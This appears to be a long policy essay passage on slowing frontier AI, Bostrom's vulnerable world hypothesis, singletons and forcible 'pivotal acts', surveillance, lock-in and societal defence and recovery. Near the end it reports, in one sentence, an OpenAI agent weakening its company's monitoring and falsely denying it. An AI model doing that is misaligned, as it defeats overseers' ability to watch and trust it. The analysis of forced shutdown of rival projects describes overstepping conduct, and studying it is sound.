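Amodei's target was "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. Gould and Bostock estimate that each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Both sets of estimates come from one model of a process that nobody has seen, and its makers favour a much longer slowdown. Still, the estimates would have to be several times too low for Amodei's measures to produce the delay he thinks necessary.

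Some of the time gained by a pause may also be lost when it ends. Bostrom supports a short pause just before launch but warns that a badly designed one could do more harm than good. One standard worry is that unused hardware would build up. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a two-year halt, the first developer to resume could use four times as much computing power as before. The jump could be more disruptive than the steady progress it replaced. Plan A addresses this problem by raising abilities in stages, which a simple moratorium with an end date does not do.

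Slowing frontier development would not stop the spread of models that already exist. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that present abilities are enough for years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. This should reassure anyone worried about lost prosperity, but it also means that job losses, persuasive falsehoods and attacks by existing agents could continue throughout a pause.

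### Whether anyone would use the time well

When people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought they had no good plan for using it. Models then could not deceive or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying them for signs of danger was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks this has changed because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and try to correct.

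Anthropic has given some account of how it is using its six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, but they measure effort, and a company could fix all its security holes without learning how to align a superintelligence.

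Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, researchers may have little to work on, and the public may conclude that pausing is pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help. Amodei argues that a pause would be useful now. Lifland agrees but differs on how much time is needed. He wants many years, because he does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic still and doubt that the field is close to being able to solve the problem.

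Nobody can settle this disagreement by measuring the pace of alignment research, because there is no agreed unit for it. Pachocki's proposal partly avoids this difficulty by tying the limit to a milestone in monitoring instead of a date. If safety research went slowly, the limit would stay in place for longer. But someone would have to decide whether developers had reached the milestone, and the companies that know the most about the models would also gain the most from a lenient decision.

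Amodei favours a similar rule that would let the government block models that passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects constant disputes over how risky a model is. He would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. This limit would be cruder because it would slow both safe and dangerous work, but an inspector could check it without first deciding what makes a model safe.

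Legislatures need time too, but most major laws take longer to pass than a four-month delay would allow. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, therefore recommend preparing before anyone knows whether a slowdown will be necessary. They look for policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. They also think good preparation might let AI advance faster later, because society could handle more of the risk.

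### Checking the companies

Voluntary measures are hard for outsiders to check, as *Same Song, New Ticker* argues in the newsletter Tech Trenches. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see the run begin. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. The company had also mentioned the delay to investors in October, in its stock-market listing documents, but Amodei announced it to the public only after the shares had begun trading.

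Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The timing of the announcement doesn't show that the safety reasons were false. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too needs better evidence than the company's own account.

Amodei's remedy is the embedded evaluators. He says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. An evaluator with access to the computing logs could find out whether a training run had started. Checking the 14-day rule would be harder, since the evaluator would have to know which jobs used the new model and what each was for.

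The arrangement has already proved less open than it sounded because, as Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies are not giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. He also supports independent audits but asks what would happen to a company that failed one. Amodei wants a law because he agrees that nobody should rely entirely on companies to regulate themselves.

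The existing national agreement is weaker than a law. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Such an accord can help companies that already want to slow down together, but it does little to restrain a company that doesn't.

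### Rivals who do not slow down

Even a perfect American law would leave China free to continue. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, the Associated Press reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. If he is right, the United States could slow down alone for a few months, long enough for the 126 days in Gould and Bostock's estimate, and keep its lead. It could not safely slow down for the one or two years Amodei wants, let alone Lifland's many years, unless China slowed down too or something held it back.

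Amodei would hold China back by restricting its access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and by stopping it from stealing or copying American models. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially because a country that is good at following may be slower when it has to make new advances itself. If so, the US has more room to slow down. But chip controls give China a reason to see pacing as a way to keep it behind, and to refuse the inspections that a longer slowdown would need.

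Early reactions support that concern. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments have nonetheless taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Lifland and Amodei reach opposite conclusions about what to do first. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. A short pause would risk only part of the American lead and would test whether China's refusal is final. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano has also called for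 a pause, until alignment and security are much better.

Plan A depends on an agreement with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that, in the scenario, American leaders see events slipping out of control but fear that China would carry on if they slowed down alone. Both governments then find a deal less frightening than the race. Semafor objects that the scenario has world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed, as in a fairy tale. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group was aiming for careful analysis, not persuasion, and the plan's introduction asks critics to compare it with other actual plans rather than with a vague hope that things will work out.

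Few rival plans are as detailed, but the detail does not make the first step more likely. In the scenario, the United States and China would have to agree by 2029 on who opens its laboratories first, which is the kind of question on which the Baruch Plan failed. If superintelligence is possible in 2027, as Zvi thinks, they may not have that long.

It is also unclear how far Amodei's objection to a pause depends on China. Zvi asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he and Lifland disagree mainly about diplomacy, but if he would not, because he thinks the benefits of AI are too great and the risks manageable, a treaty would not resolve their disagreement.

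### What enforcement could make worse

The stricter a slowdown is, the more its enforcement can add to the dangers it is meant to reduce. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept an air strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country as a last resort. They can argue that a country would be unlikely to build such a data centre if it believed the threat, and that war is better than extinction. The first argument assumes that every government shares their view of the danger. A government that thought superintelligence would be harmless, or that the warnings were a hoax to keep it weak, would see the strike as an unprovoked attack on its industry.

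Bostrom also worries that restrictions could push development into military or secret projects. These projects would still face pressure to race, but outside researchers could no longer examine their systems or report accidents. Careful developers would be the most likely to obey, so the least careful developers might end up with the most capable models. Plan A's openness is a sensible response to this danger while the agreement lasts. But if it collapsed, dozens of companies would be close to the frontier instead of a few, and all of them would have the published research.

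A successful slowdown would also be stabilising. Slower AI progress might leave governments room for a peaceful bargain, as a slower shift of power did in Powell's example. This works only if the slowdown reduces how fast one side overtakes the other, and a secret project that broke the agreement could cause the sudden shift that governments feared.

Within countries, the main complaint about safety rules is that they protect the companies already ahead. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, can easily afford evaluators, government tests and a waiting period, while a challenger near the frontier would face the same burden with much less money. It also cites a draft bill that Anthropic had offered to members of Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more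 than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules.

Amodei's November essay is stricter, and he now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. His proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would be exempt. The waiting period might even help challengers, because it delays the use of the best new model while competitors catch up with the old one. The cost of audits is a better example of an advantage for incumbents, and governments could reduce that advantage by paying for the audits.

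Finally, a temporary measure might become permanent. Officials who lift a ban take the blame if something goes wrong, while the people who would have benefited from better medicines may never know what they lost. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, cites such lost benefits as one of his reasons for rejecting a halt. An expiry date would protect against endless delay, but it would also let a dangerous system through if safety work had failed. Plan A instead keeps the limit until safety is proven, so whoever judges the proof would decide when superintelligence arrives. An authority that could also inspect every laboratory and shut down any data centre would be very hard to overrule.

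## Ending the instability by concentrating power

An authority strong enough to enforce a long slowdown in AI could also stop arms races, suppress other dangerous research and end the rivalries that keep a chaotic era unstable. Nick Bostrom has made the most careful case for creating such an authority, although he does not say whether the world should do it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

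Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass. Sooner or later hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

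The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

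- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests conflict.
- People and governments have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

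He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Atomic bombs made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | Nuclear arsenals so fragile that whoever strikes first wins safely |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | A climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm the Earth by 15 or 20 °C |
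| 0 | Responsible people cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" |

A race to superintelligence could belong to type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

Bostrom considers four ways out. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would do little against type-1 vulnerabilities. Nobody knows how many destroyers a new weapon would need to cause devastation, and the number might be one or 1,000. If that number is equally likely to fall in each of k orders of magnitude, halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the chance of devastation by log₁₀2 ÷ k, or about 0.3/k. That is ten percentage points for a range of three orders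 of magnitude and five for six, in line with Bostrom's rough estimate.

The two remaining remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones whose recordings are checked by AI in real time. The AI passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that this would take less than 1% of world output if it cost $140 per person per year. Global governance would have to deal with states that were tempted to strike first or that refused to police their own citizens.

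Both remedies might have to be in place before anyone knew they were needed. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how to kill millions with it the next. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

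### Singletons and pivotal acts

A world with both remedies would be close to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton: a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, partly because human groups have grown from small bands into nation states and international organisations. That trend has exceptions. Several empires broke up in the twentieth century, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193.

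A singleton could arise suddenly if one developer of powerful AI got far enough ahead. Some AI safety researchers have argued that the first group to build such a system safely should use it for a "pivotal act", a single action that decisively improves humanity's long-term chances. The act could be peaceful, such as copying 50 researchers' minds onto computers and running them 10,000 times faster than normal until they solved alignment. But the most discussed version is forcibly shutting down all other AI projects, for instance by destroying their chips.

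The researcher Andrew Critch argues against this version in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch 2022). He accepts that very capable AI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first developer must therefore stop them by force. He argues that long before it could do so, it would have weaker but still startling systems to show influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the whole field.

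He also thinks merely planning the act does harm. Rivals who suspect the plan will fear for their safety and race harder. Employees who accept hostility towards everyone else will struggle to trust one another, and a team that finally has the power will feel pressure to use it before someone takes it away. Critch does want humanity to be able to disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to be in charge of this.

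Readers replied that "humanity should do it" is not a plan if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. The American government's withdrawal of two leading models in June 2026 partly supports Critch by showing that a state can act within days, but that state had no such power over Chinese developers. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together. He accepts that this takes more coordination than a single act, but expects the risks to be less extreme.

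A pivotal act also requires the developer to be right about its own system. If four developers each have an independent 15% chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is safe enough to carry out the act, there is a 48% chance that at least one will make the mistake. Bostrom calls this general problem the "unilateralist's curse". A nuclear-armed rival that saw the act coming would also have the motive for sabotage or preventive war that Powell's example describes.

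### Is the world vulnerable?

The case for a singleton is much weaker if no black ball exists. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) takes seriously the hypothesis that one exists, but he doubts that anyone can test it, because it concerns all possible future technologies and people will never discover most of them. The opposite view, which he calls the friendly world hypothesis, is no easier to establish, though many technologists assume it without argument.

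One argument for a friendly world is that if there were a simple way to cause a disaster, one would have happened by accident by now. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, whereas people who understand matter can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants have never seen fire and would think it impossible. Once they learned enough chemistry, they could easily start a fire, and it might burn across the whole surface. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows why a long safe past is weak evidence about what a deliberate search will find.

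Nielsen also notes that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a virus is less dangerous to people with immunity. The same invention could therefore be a black ball in one society and a grey one in another. Bostrom accepts that protective technology can end a vulnerability, but he doubts that it will always be possible or arrive in time.

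In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom's urn treats inventions as if they arrived at random, when each one develops from earlier technology in explainable steps. Researchers could map these connections, identify the dangerous branches and direct research elsewhere. Bostrom partly anticipated this objection. He suggests that the balls may have textures that hint at their colour, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

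A detailed map would also help anyone looking for weapons. Nielsen recounts that the American bomb designer Ted Taylor described a very simple atomic bomb to a writer in deliberately vague terms, and that another physicist then worked out the design. Nor would a map stop people from pursuing technologies they knew to be dangerous. AI developers have published warnings about their own technology and continue to build it because each fears falling behind. Ćirković's criticism weakens the claim that a black ball would come as a surprise, but someone would still have to enforce a decision not to draw it.

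Other critics object that invention is not like one hand drawing one ball at a time, because many people invent things at once, most inventions change little, and the important ones usually make several futures possible. Cheap cameras and image recognition, for instance, made it easier to run a lasting dictatorship without making one inevitable. On this view, the speed of change matters as much as its direction, because people learn to cooperate only if the rules stay the same for long enough.

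*We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) criticises some AI safety proposals using Virginia Postrel's distinction between "dynamism", meaning open-ended experiment and competition, and "stasis", meaning planned stability. Worldwide surveillance would be an extreme form of stasis. But experiment also needs some stability, since contracts and competing local rules are of little use if technology makes them obsolete within months. A society could let people build houses and power stations freely and still require broad public consent for the few technologies that might overturn everything else.

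### Would the policing work?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is at least 8,000. A system that caught 99% of them would miss 80, who might destroy 80 cities. If one person could destroy the world, the system would have to catch all 8,000, and to have a 99% chance of doing so it could miss no more than about one attacker in 800,000.

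False alarms would also be a problem. If the system flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag eight million people, or about 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people to stop one attacker. Even to meet that standard, the system would have to flag only a tenth as many innocent people.

Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people it is supposed to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in *The Three-Body Problem*, the novel that gave chaotic eras their name. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, loses all faith in humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel is not evidence of how common such people are, and in the model used above, even doubling their number would raise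 the chance of devastation by only five to ten percentage points. The effect would matter more if oppression turned scientists or the system's own officers against the system, because they would know how to evade it.

### Lock-in

The main objection to concentrating power to end disorder is that it could lead to permanent domination. This would be a form of lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to change. Some past regimes lasted for centuries, but external and internal pressures could still bring them down. Bostrom lists external pressures such as invasion, emigration and competition from more successful states, and notes that they would not help against a bad singleton. Advanced AI could also weaken the internal pressures.

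| What has helped to end bad regimes | Why it might stop working |
|---|---|
| Rulers die and their successors quarrel | AI officials do not age, and a regime can copy them |
| Soldiers and police refuse orders | Machines do their work |
| Opponents organise in secret | AI monitors every conversation |
| Other states overtake or invade the country | No other states exist |
| People leave, or see that others live better | They have nowhere to go and nothing to compare |

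If each of these five had an independent 1% chance per year of ending the regime, it would last about 20 years on average. If only one remained, the regime would last about 100 years, and if none did, it might last until a natural disaster ended it. The percentages are invented, but they show how AI could prolong a tyranny by removing these risks, without making the ruler any crueller or cleverer.

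Permanent tyranny would still be difficult to achieve. The ruler's AI would have to remain loyal through every repair and redesign, and copies of one system would share its faults. Anyone who doubts that aligned AI could protect humanity indefinitely should also doubt that it could protect a dictator indefinitely. But even a few centuries of inescapable tyranny would be a terrible outcome, and people living under it could not count on it ending.

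To stop every black ball, even a good singleton must be able to defeat any group that opposes it, including one that wants to remove it for good reasons. The more reliable its protection, the harder it is to correct flaws in the singleton itself. Bostrom tries to limit this danger by supporting only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to prevent devastating conflicts between states. Keeping the power that narrow would be difficult, because cameras installed to find bomb-makers can also be used to find journalists.

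Delay can be valuable when a decision is irreversible. Suppose the present disorder carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, a singleton formed today has a 30% chance of turning out permanently bad, and people consider both outcomes equally terrible. Waiting ten years is then worthwhile if better institutions can reduce the 30% to less than about 23%. Bostrom replies that a surveillance project begun carefully in calm times might forestall a much worse one begun in a panic. That is a reason to design safeguards early, but it supports building the system only if someone is likely to build one anyway.

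### Avoiding disorder and domination together

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, thinks disorder and domination are both likely results of AI. In a 2025 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that if we "let it rip" and everyone gets powerful AI, including people who use it for fake videos, hacking and dangerous biology, the probable result is chaos. The opposite course is to "lock it down" by leaving AI to a few companies or states. The center's *The Narrow Path* argues that this probably ends in dystopia, because nobody deserves to be trusted with a million times more power than everyone else. Harris wants a "narrow path" between the two, on which power comes with matching responsibility at every level. On the podcast The Great Simplification in 2026, he still names misuse, concentrated power and mass surveillance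 as dangers to avoid together.

Matching power with responsibility is a sensible aim, but it is too general to guide a government's actions. Nora Ammann, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, discusses more specific tools in *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*, a January 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast episode about domination and chaos. They include coalitions of people and AI systems, better methods for supervising AI, software with formal guarantees against certain faults, and AI-supported bargaining.

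Governments often fail to agree when each conceals what it would accept. An AI mediator could receive both sides' secret terms, search thousands of possible deals and reveal only one that both prefer to conflict. AI could also monitor data centres and report violations without disclosing trade secrets. This would reduce bluffing and suspicion, but it would not solve the commitment problem unless the agreement also kept either side from getting far ahead.

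Mutual checks are meant to prevent anyone from gaining such an advantage. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only with the permission of several independent bodies and shows each official only the information the task requires. Suppose each of five such bodies has a 10% chance of approving an abuse of power and a 90% chance of approving a justified emergency measure.

| Whose approval is necessary | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified measure goes ahead |
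|---|---|---|
| A single body | 10% | 90% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring any three of the five bodies to agree improves both results, which is a strong argument for dividing power. But this rule works only if the bodies fail independently. If all five relied on AI from one developer, whoever that AI was secretly loyal to could control every vote. Even with full independence, a would-be ruler who tried once a year would have a 58% chance of succeeding within a century, and one success could be enough for lock-in.

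Nielsen thinks surveillance might be compatible with freedom. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, knew about most citizens, yet companies like Apple have done much less harm than he would have expected. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of liberty. Obvious first steps would be outside oversight and dividing the work among organisations with different motives. But the comparison with Apple is only mildly reassuring, because Apple has no police force and its customers can leave.

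### The time available

None of these proposals is close to ready as a complete system. The Future of Life Institute presents Ammann's ideas as a way to steer a slow AI takeoff, and Nielsen describes his as a sketch that needs extensive work. The nuclear hotline and the Non-Proliferation Treaty each took governments well over a decade, and they may have much less time with AI. AI might draft and compare agreements much faster than diplomats, but it can't make a parliament ratify an agreement or a rival trust it. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept the other's model as a mediator, especially after an OpenAI agent weakened the company's monitoring and falsely denied doing so.

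If superintelligence is many years away, or a verified slowdown delays it, governments could test these tools on small disputes before relying on them for large ones. If it arrives in a year or two, they will need to rely on simpler checks. A country could require several independent officials to approve any use of AI by its army or police against its own citizens, keep records that courts can inspect, and prevent any one executive from secretly changing what the most capable models obey. It could adopt these rules without a treaty and before anyone had solved alignment. The rules would make it harder to seize power at home but would do little to stop a race with other countries.

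## Surviving the instability: preparation, response and recovery

If treaties, pauses and checks on power fall short, some of the shocks of a chaotic era will still arrive, and societies will have to limit the damage. Unlike a worldwide slowdown, preparing for these shocks doesn't require rivals to agree. A hospital can buy a generator and a city can practise restarting its power grid, whatever the US and Chinese governments decide about superintelligence. Such measures help more against some dangers than others, and against some they hardly help at all.

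### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale, and then either kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. Prevention can stop it at the first stage, response at the second, and what the paper calls "resilience" at the third. Resilience usually has a broader meaning, so recovery is a clearer name for the third defence.

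The chance that a particular danger causes extinction is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it starts a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves p. Taking five percentage points off each has very different effects: p falls to 0.075% if they come off c, to 0.05% if they come off g, and to zero if they come off e.

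Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask how many times their money could halve each factor. The first halvings are usually the cheapest, so a large budget should go to all three layers, except any that can hardly work. For example, nobody can keep the damage local once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

The multiplication is correct only if g and e describe the conditions that the catastrophe creates. People who estimate each layer separately can badly underestimate the risk when one cause weakens all three. Suppose that each layer has a 10% chance of failing in calm times and a 50% chance in a chaotic era, and that the two conditions are equally likely. Each layer's average chance of failing is 30%, and multiplying the three averages gives a 2.7% chance that all three fail. The true chance is 6.3%,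 the average of 0.1% in calm times and 12.5% in a chaotic era. Halving either the chance of a chaotic era or one layer's chance of failing during it would reduce the total to 3.2%.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the deadliest accident in aviation history as an example of a shared cause. Two airliners collided on an airport runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted many planes to this one. The congestion blocked the separate taxi route that would normally have kept the planes apart.

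### Buying time to adapt

In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", where "d" stands mainly for defence and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He prefers tools that people can run for themselves, so that they don't need a singleton to keep them safe. But many tools can be used for both defence and attack. A program that finds flaws in a hospital's software lets staff fix them, but a criminal who runs it first can use the flaws to break in.

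Defenders therefore need a head start. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this an "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can see a dangerous capability coming and when almost anyone can use it. She argues against trying to keep such capabilities out of people's hands permanently, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose to do with terrorists. Like a cap on chips, such controls would have to reach more and more people as AI got cheaper. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough soil.

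*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how quickly training costs can fall. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate, a capability that first cost $1 billion would cost $1 million after six years. If the price fell tenfold every year, it would take three years, and a theft or public release could end the buffer overnight.

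Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release a little and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Governments could use the time to train the operators of power and water systems, stockpile protective equipment, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. She offers these ideas as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from a capability without changing the capability or its spread. For an attack on a power grid, they would try to:

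- avoid the attack, for example through agreements to trace and prosecute attackers;
- defend against it, by using AI to find and repair weaknesses first;
- remedy the damage, with spare equipment, compensation and rehearsed repairs.

Societies have to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses work. This can be slow, and societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. If one round took two years, a six-year buffer would allow three rounds, but a one-year buffer would end before the first was finished. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI moves very fast, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats and a political crisis arrive within a few years.

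### Emergency teams

An early response is especially valuable when damage grows by itself. If infections double every three days, a team that starts work on day nine faces eight times the original number, while one that starts on day 30 faces about 1,000 times as many. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend keeping teams and plans ready before an emergency, and they warn against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

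A comment under Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* describes an attempt to create a standing team for volatile periods. The organisers nearly founded it around 2022, but a grant from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that year, never arrived. Other funders declined to provide between $200,000 and $500,000, in some cases because they saw little use in preparing for such periods. Meanwhile, they put tens of millions of dollars into testing AI models. The commenter thought that about $1 million could still be enough to start a similar team.

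The commenter wanted the money, so this account of why others refused it is not neutral. A private team also couldn't order a company to shut down its servers, but it could keep specialists on call and rehearse with the officials who have that power. This would cost far less than most proposals in this field.

The United States had been weakening its public cybersecurity teams. According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), its main civilian cybersecurity agency had lost more than 1,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, and in the spring his administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the board which reviewed major cyber incidents had been empty since January 2025, after the administration dismissed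 its members midway through an investigation of Chinese hacking.

### Recovering from a collapse

Recovery depends first on food. An adult can live for a year on roughly 220 kilograms of grain, so eight billion people would need about 1.8 billion tonnes. World stocks are around 900 million tonnes and would last about six months even if every country shared them, which is unlikely. A larger reserve would be most useful after a disaster that ruined harvests, such as a nuclear war that darkened the sky.

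Refuges could protect a few people from a pandemic that travellers had carried almost everywhere. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a proposal by Karim Jebari for isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people inside at all times. They also cite Nick Beckstead, who thinks refuges would add little because submarine crews, remote peoples and existing shelters already provide similar protection. Beckstead's objection is weaker for long disasters, since submarine crews must eventually return to port for food.

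Survivors would then have to rebuild, possibly more than once. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, sets out three models of this process. In each, civilisation moves between states such as "preindustrial", "industrial" and "time of perils" until it dies out or settles other star systems, which the post equates with lasting safety.

In the simplest model, every rebuilt civilisation has the same prospects. Suppose each has a 50% chance of reaching safety, a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of a collapse from which people rebuild. The chance of eventual safety is then 50/(50 + 10), or 83%, both at the start and after any collapse. In the second model, prospects get worse after each collapse, for instance because earlier civilisations have used up the easily reached coal and phosphorus. If every collapse halves the chance of success and the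 chance of extinction stays at 10%, the chance of eventual safety is 65% at the start and 39% after one collapse.

These percentages are illustrative, and the post does not yet estimate the real ones. But the choice of model affects what people should protect. If resources limit how often humanity can rebuild, a nuclear war that destroys those resources may be worse than a pandemic that leaves them in place, and saving resources for later generations may matter more than rebuilding quickly.

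The third model includes smaller setbacks. A depression that set progress back ten years would prolong the time of perils by ten years. At a yearly risk of 0.2%, this would add about two percentage points to the chance of a collapse.

### Mythos and the head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start of the kind Toner describes. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this "differential access".

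By 22 May the partners had already used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

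Outsiders disagreed about how much of this was new. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. It could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because spending on the search had also risen sharply. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, which suggests that earlier tools had already found most of the others.

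The head start may have been short. Five weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had matched Mythos in outside tests. Epoch AI rated the standard GPT-5.5 well below Mythos. Even if OpenAI had caught up, attackers would not benefit until someone gave them access or released a similar model without effective safeguards.

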